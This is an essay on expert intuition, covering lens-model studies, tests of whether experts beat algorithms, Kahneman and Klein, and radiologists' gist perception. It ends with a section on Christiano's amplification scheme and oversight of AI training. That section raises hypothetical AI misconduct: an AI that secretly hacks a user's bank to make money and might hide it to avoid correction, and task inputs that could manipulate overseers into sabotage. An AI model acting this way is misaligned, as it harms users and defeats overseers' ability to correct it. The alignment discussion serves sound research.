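In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tested combinations of this kind in five business forecasting situations. They found that a statistical model combined with a manager's forecast always did better than either alone. The combination raised $R^2$ by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies that the better one explained roughly 56% of the variance. If the better one was usually the model, the managers' $C$ would have been around 0.45, far above the averages in the lens model studies.

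Judgment also helps economic forecasters somewhat. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared forecasts from four prominent forecasters, who adjusted their models' output, with forecasts from three unadjusted models. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, and adjustments to a given model's forecasts improved them more often than not, though there were significant exceptions.

Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores that their linear copies also used. But a manager forecasting sales may know something that isn't in the company's database, such as that a competitor is about to cut its prices. Any advantage from knowing this raises $C$, even though the manager could state the fact in one sentence.

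### What a high or low C leaves open

A high $C$ may therefore reflect an unrecorded cue rather than skill in combining cues. Karelaia and Hogarth give this explanation for the difference between tasks where researchers supplied the cues and tasks where judges had to find or assess them. They suggest that judges who had to find or assess the cues were using information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. Many of the experts may have done the same.

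$C$ can also be high because the expert follows a rule that is easy to state but isn't a weighted sum, such as "Leave the building if it is hot *and* quiet." A linear formula would count heat and quiet separately, so it would misjudge a room that is very hot but noisy, or very quiet but cool.

A low $C$ also doesn't show that the expert can state the rule. Suppose sensors had recorded the heat, the noise and the effect of the water at hundreds of fires, and the lieutenant's orders to withdraw closely followed a weighted sum of the three. His $C$ would be near zero, and his skill at weighting the three would appear in $G$. He would still have been unable to say why he left the house. Psychologists call a formula like this *paramorphic*, meaning it reproduces someone's judgments without describing how the person reached them.

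The design of most of these studies also keeps tacit perception out of the leftover. In about five-sixths of the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth could classify, the researchers gave the judges the cues, usually as numbers. As with MYCIN, someone had already done the perceiving before the judges began. A study might, for example, give them a column headed "looks ill, 1 to 7".

In a study that Hillel Einhorn published in 1972, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They coded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did. Dawes concludes from findings like this that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

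In the equation, the doctors' codes are recorded cues, so neither $G$ nor $C$ measures the perception that produced them. A researcher who looked only at $C$ could easily conclude that the doctors had contributed nothing, although the formula would have had no data without their codes.

### Testing for information that no algorithm had

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that avoids the dependence on linear formulas. Write $X$ for the recorded data, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat Y$ for the expert's prediction. The test starts from the hypothesis that

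$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X,$$

which means that once we know the recorded data, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. If this is false, the expert is using something that no algorithm could get from those data, however sophisticated it was.

The researchers pair cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close to identical as possible. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. They then count the errors across all the pairs, and repeat the process many times. An algorithm has to treat identical cases identically, so if the expert's real predictions are nearly always more accurate than the shuffled ones, the expert must have distinguished cases that looked the same in the data.

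Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded data were the nine inputs to a standard risk score, including pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient had fainted. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

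Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44. In each of these 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the pairs, while guessing would have been right in about 22.

Yet the doctors weren't clearly more accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and had an accuracy of about 55%, compared with about 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, and the rule admitted 98%. An expert can have valuable information and still make more mistakes than a simple rule, so comparing their accuracy can't show whether the expert has anything to add.

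The main difficulty is that the doctor's decision may have influenced the outcome. A patient in the hospital can get an urgent procedure more easily than one who has gone home, so two equally sick patients might have different recorded outcomes because the doctor admitted only one of them. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, and that counting readmissions catches many of the patients who should have stayed. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

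Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that the doctors' judgment was tacit. The researchers' own example of missing information is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores and which any doctor could write down. The test and the lens model pick up different things:

| Source of the expert's accuracy | Raises $C$ | Detectable by the swapping test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs recorded cues well, without knowing the weights | No | No |
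| Responds to a pattern in the recorded cues that isn't a weighted sum | Yes | No |
| Knows a relevant fact that nobody recorded | Yes | Yes |
| Perceives something unrecorded and can't describe it | Yes | Yes |

Neither measure can distinguish an unrecorded fact from an unrecorded perception. Both also miss the skill of a clinician who weighs the recorded cues well but does not know how she does it.

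### When the expert and the algorithm see the same picture

The swapping test needs cases with matching records, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a chosen class of algorithms, $\mathcal F$. A group $S$ qualifies if

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal F,$$

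where $\alpha$ is a small number. Within such a group, none of the algorithms does much to separate patients who have the disease from those who don't. If an expert's verdicts still correlate with the truth there, the expert has picked up something that the algorithms missed.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition to detect collapsed lungs. Overall, three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients.

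This result is weaker than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The algorithms classified every patient as having one, so they were right about 106. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 real cases, so following this radiologist instead would have given 107 right answers, only one more. The radiologist's verdicts still carried information, since about half of the patients cleared had no collapsed lung, compared with 28% of the whole group.

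The result is still closer to a measurement of skill than the one from the emergency departments, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray and couldn't have been using a conversation with the patient or any other unrecorded fact. They found something in the image that eight particular algorithms had missed, though newer algorithms might find it too. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) shows that, in general, the conclusion depends on the choice of $\mathcal F$. An expert who adds something beyond a few existing programs may only be using a better rule, but if $\mathcal F$ contains every rule that a human mind could plausibly carry out, the expert must have information from outside the data.

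The correct answers for the X-rays also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists. A habit that radiologists share would therefore count as accuracy even if it had nothing to do with the patient's lung.

Added information does not have to come from expertise, either. In the same work, Alur, Raghavan and Shah examined predictions of whether groups had solved an escape-room puzzle, based on photographs taken just after the attempt. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their range of ages, while the human judges saw the photograph itself. The best combined algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of judges. But the judges' guesses still added information everywhere the researchers checked, even when the judges had no training, perhaps because they could see whether people looked pleased.

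A test for tacit judgment would need experts to write down what they had seen, and none of these studies asked them to. The 2024 method could accommodate this, because it accepts free text, such as a doctor's notes, as well as a yes or no. Researchers could add the notes to the algorithm and then check whether the doctor's verdict still improves the prediction. Any improvement would come from something the notes left out. An interviewer would still have to ask the doctor to find out whether they had been *unable* to write it down.

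## When an unexplained judgment deserves trust

Statistical tests of an expert's judgment require a long record of cases with known outcomes. The crew in the burning house had only an order from a lieutenant who couldn't explain it. People in their position need to know in advance which kinds of unexplained judgment are usually right. The best-known answer comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree.

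Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt sure that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity, and he gave the army a structured interview that left intuition until the end.

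Gary Klein started by studying fire commanders whose instincts seemed excellent. He and Daniel Kahneman worked through their differences over several years, and they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the issues that matter.

### Something to learn and a chance to learn it

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. People can recognize only what they have learned, and can learn only regularities that exist. They therefore think skilled intuition requires both a *valid environment*, where cues are related to outcomes regularly enough for people to learn the pattern, and an adequate opportunity to learn it through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

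Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to have both practice and valid cues. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers eventually drew out a range of cues, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few opposite to the signs in adults. A stock trader has plenty of practice but probably no valid cues, because if public information reliably showed that a stock was about to rise, other traders would already have bid up the price.

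An environment can be valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bet still wins more often, so players can learn to recognize it.

Sometimes the cues are valid but people don't learn to use them. The doctors in Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease coded useful cues but combined them badly, perhaps because they seldom found out how long a particular patient survived. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

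The two conditions are useful only if someone can check them without first knowing whether the experts are any good. Otherwise we might call firefighting a valid environment because commanders do well at it, and then trust commanders because the environment is valid. A statistical formula can partly provide this independent check. If it predicts the outcome from recorded cues, the environment must be at least that predictable. But its failure doesn't prove that the environment is unpredictable, since the expert may be using cues that nobody recorded.

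### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein argue that people usually can't tell where an intuition came from and that correct intuitions feel no different from wrong ones, so asking experts how sure they are doesn't settle whether to trust them. In a well-known puzzle they use as an example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton get it wrong, though a few seconds of arithmetic would show the mistake.

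How confident people feel often depends on whether the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak. An interviewer who hears that a candidate is punctual, tidy and organized may feel surer with each fact, though the three facts are nearly the same. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

A lieutenant's feeling of certainty is weak evidence that he is right, because a new recruit might feel equally certain. His years of fighting house fires are much better evidence, and they are a reason to take his judgment seriously.

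### Skilled at one task and not at the next

A person's years in a profession can also mislead, because someone may be skilled at some of its tasks and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal. Auditors may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a company's product will sell well, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

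In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which occupations showed real expertise. Chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

Kahneman thinks that fractionated expertise helps explain the illusion of validity. A psychotherapist learns quickly whether a remark has upset a patient, but slowly or never whether a prediction about the patient's next five years was right. Success with the short-term judgments makes the therapist confident about the long-term ones too. Klein, however, finds that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they would soon suffer for a mistake. If both are right, experts know the limits of their skill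 mainly in jobs where exceeding those limits soon has bad consequences for them.

### What the two men still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts humbled, and Klein enjoys hearing about formal procedures that fail. They also have different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong. Their conditions for trusting intuition can't settle that disagreement, because nobody has counted how many professional judgments meet them.

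The standard of comparison makes a more practical difference. Klein's colleagues usually compare a professional with the best people in the same field, while Kahneman's compare the professional with the best possible use of the available information. An experienced clinician can easily beat a novice and lose to a formula, so Klein's colleagues would call her an expert and Kahneman's would call her judgment flawed. A hospital needs the first comparison to choose whom to put on duty, and the second to decide whether to replace her judgment with a formula.

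Kahneman and Klein also differ over staff resistance to a new algorithm. Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees grounds for doubting the algorithm. They agree that an algorithm needs the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change, and that people should keep monitoring it once it is in use.

### The record against expert judgment

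The psychologist Paul Meehl began the case against expert judgment in 1954, when he reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at college and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

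In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Kahneman and Klein give the results:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No real difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician more accurate | 8 | 6% |

When a formula and a doctor do equally well, a hospital might reasonably prefer the formula because it is usually cheaper and easier to check. But a tie also means that the doctor's judgment was as trustworthy as the formula, and the clinicians did at least as well as the formula in more than half of the studies.

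Kahneman and Klein think the formulas won mainly where the cues were weak. A formula can find a weak cue in a large set of cases and apply it consistently, while people are inconsistent, as Goldberg's psychologists were. The studies did not show clinicians overlooking strong, obvious cues. Grove and colleagues also left out forecasts of things other than people, including the weather, where forecasters learn every day whether they were right. Reviews of this kind often pool very different professions, which *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* gives as one reason doctors find them hard to apply. The record is strong evidence against trusting a psychologist's hunch about whether a prisoner will reoffend, but it has little bearing on whether a fire commander can tell that a floor is unsafe.

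Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested political forecasts by collecting tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts between the 1980s and the early 2000s. The questions included whether a government would keep power or a country would go to war. Kahneman and Klein summarize his result as showing that experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on accidents, such as the sex of the fertilized egg that became Hitler.

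That conclusion is probably too strong. Tetlock also found that statistical formulas that projected past trends did better than the experts, so the outcomes he asked about were at least partly predictable. Later, he and Barbara Mellers ran forecasting tournaments in which some volunteers consistently did better than others, mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year. Short-term political forecasting therefore seems to be a skill that some people have, but a career spent commenting on politics doesn't reliably teach it.

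### Family doctors' gut feelings about cancer

Substantial evidence also supports expert judgment, including judgments that doctors find hard to explain. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, reviewed research on family doctors who felt that something was wrong with a patient. The doctors described quickly summing up many cues, such as a change in the patient's color or in how the patient sat and spoke. They often sensed that the patient was unwell before they thought of cancer.

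Four of the studies allowed a comparison. Doctors had recorded a gut feeling about 3,155 patients, and 199 of them (6.3%) turned out to have cancer, compared with 249 (1.7%) of the 14,265 other patients. Combining the studies, Friedemann Smith and colleagues estimate that a gut feeling multiplied the odds of cancer by 4.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.26 to 7.94. The results varied a lot between studies, mostly because of a Danish study whose patients had already been referred for urgent tests. Without it, the estimate rises to 5.43.

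This makes a gut feeling about as informative as a single classic symptom. Unexplained weight loss, for example, multiplies the odds of lung cancer by about 4.3. Weight loss was also one of the most common triggers of gut feelings, so the feeling may simply reflect that symptom. In a Norwegian study, doctors investigated 89.5% of patients who gave them a gut feeling and 30.6% of the others, so they may have found some cancers sooner only because they were looking.

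Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, addressed part of this problem. They had 155 Spanish family doctors complete a questionnaire about their gut feelings immediately after seeing each patient, then checked the medical records two months later. The odds of cancer or another serious disease were 5.3 times as high when the doctor felt a sense of alarm, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had any symptom from a list associated with cancer. The feeling therefore added diagnostic information to a crude record of symptoms, though it might have added less to a more detailed one. Only nine of the patients were diagnosed with cancer within six months, so the result mostly concerns other diseases.

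Gut feelings also seem to improve with practice. Among patients referred on a gut feeling in a Dutch study, 43% of those referred by doctors with more than 15 years' experience were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors. Kahneman and Klein's conditions predict this difference, although older doctors may also have older patients, who get cancer more often.

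### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists provide a cleaner test because researchers can control what they see and for how long. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second, then asked them to rate how abnormal each one looked and mark the location of the abnormality on an outline of the breast. The radiologists could distinguish women with cancer from healthy women much better than chance, but they were no better than guessing at locating the abnormality.

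The signal extended beyond the tumor. Radiologists still did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or a small patch of tissue that excluded the tumor. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, extended this work to old mammograms, with no visible sign of cancer, from women who developed it later. Given a random pair of women, one with cancer and one healthy, a typical radiologist would give the woman with cancer the higher rating about 81% of the time when her tumor was visible, but only about 56% of the time when the radiologist saw her old mammogram. Guessing would give 50%, and 20 of the 23 radiologists scored above that on the old mammograms.

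Training matters. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* reports that untrained people do no better than chance, even with unlimited time. But radiologists' first impressions are erratic. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, and only 13 met the minimum standard for consistency between their own ratings. Agreement between different radiologists was even lower.

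To compare such judgments, we need the hit rate (the share of sick patients who raise an alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy patients who do). Psychologists often combine them into one number,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. After half a second, radiologists reading mammograms score about 1. This could mean 69% hits with 31% false alarms or, for a more cautious reader, 39% hits with 10% false alarms. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists noticed just over 70% of abnormalities in chest X-rays after a fifth of a second. Their $d'$ was also 1, which implies that they raised false alarms on roughly a third of the normal images.

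| Judgment | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feelings about cancer, four studies | 44% | 17% | 6% |
| Spanish doctors' sense of alarm | 59% | 21% | 12% |
| Half-second glimpse of a mammogram, cautious reader | 39% | 10% | about 1% |
| Ordinary mammogram screening | 70–80% | about 10% | about 2% |

The last column for mammograms assumes that 0.3% of the women have cancer, as in North American screening. Because serious disease is rare, most alarms are false, whether they come from a careful reading or a glimpse. So an unexplained judgment can deserve enough trust to justify a blood test but not surgery. Likewise, if the lieutenant's order had been wrong, his crew would have lost only a few minutes.

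A doctor's sense of reassurance calls for more caution than these figures suggest. When the Spanish doctors felt no alarm, they were right in about 98% of cases, but over 95% of all their patients had no new serious disease. The doctors felt no alarm about roughly four in ten of the patients who had such disease.

### When nothing in memory matches

This evidence all comes from situations that the experts had met many times. An expert may still see a new situation as a familiar type, because one familiar feature can be enough to suggest it. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had taken it for an attacking fighter, and some reported that it was descending toward them, although the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. They seem to have decided that they were under attack and then seen what they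 expected of an attack.

In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players positions that contained both a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one, and asked for the shortest win. Many players found the familiar sequence and then couldn't find the shorter one. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, players of the same strength did find the shorter one. When the familiar sequence was available, the experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker.

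The chess players said they were looking for a better solution, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. Their reports were sincere but wrong, and a transcript of their thinking would have recorded an open-minded search. Moderate expertise creates this problem, but greater expertise eventually protects against it, since the very best players were much less susceptible.

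In experiments published in 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. When the suits were given new names, both groups adjusted quickly. In normal bridge, whoever wins a round plays first in the next one. When the player of the lowest card went first instead, the experts' play suffered more than the novices', at least initially. Experts plan a whole hand around who will play first in each round, which novices rarely do, and those plans no longer worked.

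These players knew that the rules had changed. Outside a laboratory, people may miss such a change because the situation looks familiar. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports had lost their heat shielding. The fire might have looked like others they had fought, but the building would not stand as long.

### Would an imitator lose much in a new situation?

These results suggest an argument for imitators that learn from written reasoning. Intuition deserves trust only where people have had many chances to learn the cues. In a situation without precedent, nobody has had those chances, so a careful expert has to reason step by step instead of relying on recognition. People can write those steps down, so an imitator that has learned them but not the intuition would lose little, and it might even avoid a familiar idea that would mislead the expert.

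The commanders at the burning oil tank argued over options for two days, roughly as this argument would lead us to expect. The argument is also strong for judgments in barely predictable environments, such as stock picking, where an expert's intuition deserves little trust even in ordinary cases.

But a new situation is rarely entirely new. Before Wagner Dodge could invent his escape fire, he had to see that the main fire was going to catch his crew, and he had years of experience judging how fast a grass fire moves. A doctor facing an unknown disease still has to judge which patients look dangerously ill. The research on family doctors suggests this judgment doesn't depend on recognizing the disease, because they often felt a patient was unwell before they had any diagnosis in mind.

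An expert and an imitator can be equally good at the new part of a problem and still differ in how often they solve it, because small weaknesses on the familiar parts add up. Suppose a problem requires four familiar judgments and one new one, and the solution works only if all five are right. The expert gets each familiar judgment right 95% of the time and the imitator 80%, while both have a 50% chance on the new one. If the errors are independent, the expert succeeds 0.95⁴ × 0.5 = 41% of the time and the imitator 0.8⁴ × 0.5 = 20%, so the expert is about twice as likely to succeed. The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores that someone who notices a mistake can often correct it.

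A defender of the argument could reply that someone can write down the familiar parts and give them to the imitator as facts. This works for some parts, as it did for MYCIN, but an experiment with skin conditions suggests that it doesn't work for all. Larrick and Feiler describe how researchers gave doctors either a photograph, an accurate list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees made better diagnoses when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when the photograph came after it. Many items on the list were irrelevant, and the experts were better at picking out the relevant ones when they looked for themselves.

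Recognition also helps experts notice that a situation is new, because they can compare it with what normally happens and see that something doesn't fit. Klein regards this as a mark of real expertise. It is a different ability from sensing whether one's own intuition is reliable, which he and Kahneman think people do badly. The lieutenant could notice the mismatch because he knew kitchen fires well. Without that knowledge, he would have had much less reason to stop and think, and might have kept spraying water at the kitchen.

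## Whether a skill survives when the task is split into small steps

The lieutenant in the burning house felt the heat, noticed the quiet and saw that the water wasn't putting out the fire. Suppose three colleagues outside had each been given one of these facts in a note, and a fourth had to decide from their replies whether to withdraw the crew. They might have reached the same decision, but without his feeling that something was wrong, because none of them would have experienced all three things together. A well-known proposal for training AI systems depends on groups like this working well.

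### Answering a large question with small ones

In *Capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2016), Paul Christiano uses *amplification* to mean combining many short-lived copies of a person or model, each answering a small question, to answer a large one. In his example, a model can't determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with access to copies of the model asks one how to measure solubility, another how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams), and another how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

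Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. Write $X$ for the model, $H$ for the human, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the human working with several copies of the model. Developers train the model to give the combined team's answers directly, then build a new team from the improved model, and so on. In simplified form,

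$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n).$$

If this works, the model ends up approximating a team too large for anyone to assemble. If each member consults two others, down through 99 levels, the team has about 10³⁰ members, but each round of training only has to add one level. Christiano and colleagues intend the method for questions that no single person could judge well, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better.

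The *overseer* is the human, or group of humans and models, whose answers train the system. Christiano is particularly interested in a *low-bandwidth overseer*, who sees only small pieces of a task and never the whole input. The whole input might be too long for anyone to read. It might also contain an argument that would persuade the overseer to sabotage the work, and the same argument would persuade every copy of the overseer who saw it. Developers can test short queries much more thoroughly. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million typical queries would include no such attack, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰ queries.

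Some tasks split perfectly. One of the tasks in the 2018 paper involves a fixed shuffle $\sigma$ of 64 items, and the question is where item $x$ ends up after many repetitions. Since

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big),$$

one copy can work out where the item is after 20 shuffles, and another can work out where an item in that position goes after 20 more. Neither has to see the whole shuffle. On five tasks of this sort, models trained by amplification learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

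### A skill that cannot be split

Christiano's essay also describes a skill that amplification would certainly lose. In his example, his brain contains a random function $f$, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to each string of 0s and 1s as if by coin toss. The only way for anyone, including him, to find a string's value is for someone to read him the string at one bit per second, after which he announces the value. A copy of him that lasts at most $N$ seconds can hear at most $N$ bits. He shows that a team of such copies, however large, can only guess the value of a string with $N+1$ bits.

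The proof has two steps:

1. The team can work only by consulting copies and combining what they say, and each copy can supply values of $f$ only for strings of up to $N$ bits. The whole team therefore amounts to a computation that uses $f$ on those strings alone. This remains true if the team grows, or if developers train a model on its answers and build another team from that model.
2. Because $f$ is random, its values on strings of up to $N$ bits are independent of its values on longer ones. Whatever answer $T(x)$ the team gives for a string $x$ of $N+1$ bits,

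$$\Pr\big[T(x) = f(x) \,\big|\, f(y) \text{ for all } |y| \le N\big] = \tfrac12.$$

If $N = 3$, the team can find the value of all 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings of one to three bits. If someone asks about 1011, the team might learn that $f(101) = 1$, $f(011) = 0$ and $f(10) = 1$, but none of this bears on $f(1011)$, which a single copy who lasted one second longer could give immediately. All 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of assigning values to the 16 strings of four bits are consistent with everything the team knows.

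### Why real skills lose less

An expert's judgment is not a random function. If it were, experience would be useless, because past cases would not help her judge the next one. Parts of a real case usually carry some information. For example, a hot living room makes a hidden fire more likely, even before anyone mentions the noise. A team that sees only parts should therefore do better than guessing, though often worse than an expert who sees everything.

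How much the team loses depends on whether its members know what to tell each other. Suppose two copies each read half of a long random string and must determine whether the whole string contains an odd number of 1s. Neither half alone reveals anything about the answer, but the copies can solve the problem perfectly if each reports whether the number of 1s in its half is odd. The total is odd exactly when one half has an odd number and the other has an even number. If the answer were instead a random function of the string, a short report would not be enough, because changing any bit might change the answer. A copy that had read half the string would have to pass on that entire half.

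Tacit judgment probably lies between these cases. A short report might be enough, but the person writing it doesn't know what to include. Listing everything may not help either, since a full list made experienced doctors worse at diagnosing skin conditions.

Splitting the task can also help when experts know which features to report but combine them badly. The doctors who coded biopsies for Hodgkin's disease combined features badly when they made a *whole judgment*, a judgment by someone who sees the entire case at once.

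### Translation and understanding what someone wants

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, suggested translation as a realistic counterpart to the random function. A translator has learned from many English sentences and their French versions, but she may be able to access what she learned only by reading a sentence and seeing what French comes to mind. If she sees three words at a time, much of her skill becomes unusable. Christiano agrees and expects translation quality to fall. He thinks that after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

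Dai asked Christiano to show how copies would work out the meaning of a subtly ambiguous sentence about "some of the undisciplined children" in a man's class, who were unable to keep still for long. Christiano separated the phrase about the children from the rest, had copies list plausible meanings for each part, and had others judge which combinations made sense. This readily gives the reading that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, but the sentence might also mean that the undisciplined children generally couldn't. Christiano wasn't sure the copies would find this second reading unless they searched a very large database of how people use such phrases or systematically tried nearby meanings.

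Dai worries more about how an AI system would interpret instructions than about French. The system has to understand what a user is asking for and also keep the user in control, which alignment researchers call *corrigibility*. Dai says he would do this himself by forming a picture of the person, interpreting the request in light of it, and balancing the request against the person's values. He can't see into most of this process. If overseers can't either, those who see only fragments of a task may take requests too literally without realizing it. In one of his examples, an AI that is told to make money hacks into the user's bank in secret because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong.

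Christiano would call this incompetence. He would call it a failure of corrigibility only if the system did something like hide the break-in to avoid correction. He thinks developers can more plausibly prevent failures of corrigibility than incompetence, because a system has to act to escape correction but can misunderstand someone without trying. He also thinks a competent system would easily avoid the mistake in the bank example. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves Dai's concern partly unanswered, because a system that is bad at guessing what people care about may not know which of its actions to mention.

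### The argument and the replies to it

Dai's case against splitting tasks into very small pieces can be set out as four premises:

1. Some of an expert's skill works only when the expert takes in the whole case.
2. With a low-bandwidth overseer, nobody ever takes in the whole case.
3. Copies who see the parts can't make up for this by exchanging messages.
4. The lost skill matters, because a system without it will be less capable or less safe.

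If all four are true, amplification will produce worse systems in some respects than training a model directly on experts' whole judgments.

In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth goes further than the first premise and claims that all thinking consists of steps whose inner workings we can't observe, which he calls primitives. Working out where a ball will land is one, and so is a chess player's sense that a position is promising. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan reportedly solved one hard problem by asking himself what the answer should look like, realizing that it was a continued fraction, and then asking himself which one. According to Harth, we call this intuition because Ramanujan couldn't explain it afterwards, but Ramanujan was thinking the same way as everyone else, with much more powerful primitives.

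People can split a task only as far as their primitives, and they usually acquire new primitives through long experience. A developer could start with copies of an expert, but copies who last an hour can't add much to what the expert already knows, even if every copy sees the whole task. Christiano's essay gives a similar example, in which copies of someone who has never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each lasts a day. Together they would have to explain the theory correctly, though perhaps no copy would ever understand it. He says this sounds like a hard problem.

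One reply is that a team of 10³⁰ doesn't have to think as a person does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, is unconvinced by the case against such teams because they could try a vast number of possibilities. Copies without Ramanujan's gift might generate continued fractions and test each one. This works only if copies who each see only part of the problem can recognize a right answer, but nobody can check a proposed value for $f(1011)$ without hearing all four bits. Christiano acknowledges that a huge search may also turn up wrong answers that fool the checkers.

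The second premise describes a choice, since developers could show overseers more of the task and accept a greater risk that something in it will manipulate them. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained model receives the whole input and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. But its training rewards it for matching the team, so if the team's translations are clumsy, a model that matches them perfectly will produce clumsy translations too, though probably much faster.

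Christiano disputes the third premise, claiming that people can distribute anything they can formalize. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had offered calculus as an example of understanding that short-lived individuals couldn't share. Christiano answered that each copy can apply one written rule, and that a mathematician's intuition only reaches the same results faster. This argument is convincing for calculus, but it doesn't apply to judgments that nobody has formalized, least of all those that words may not be able to express.

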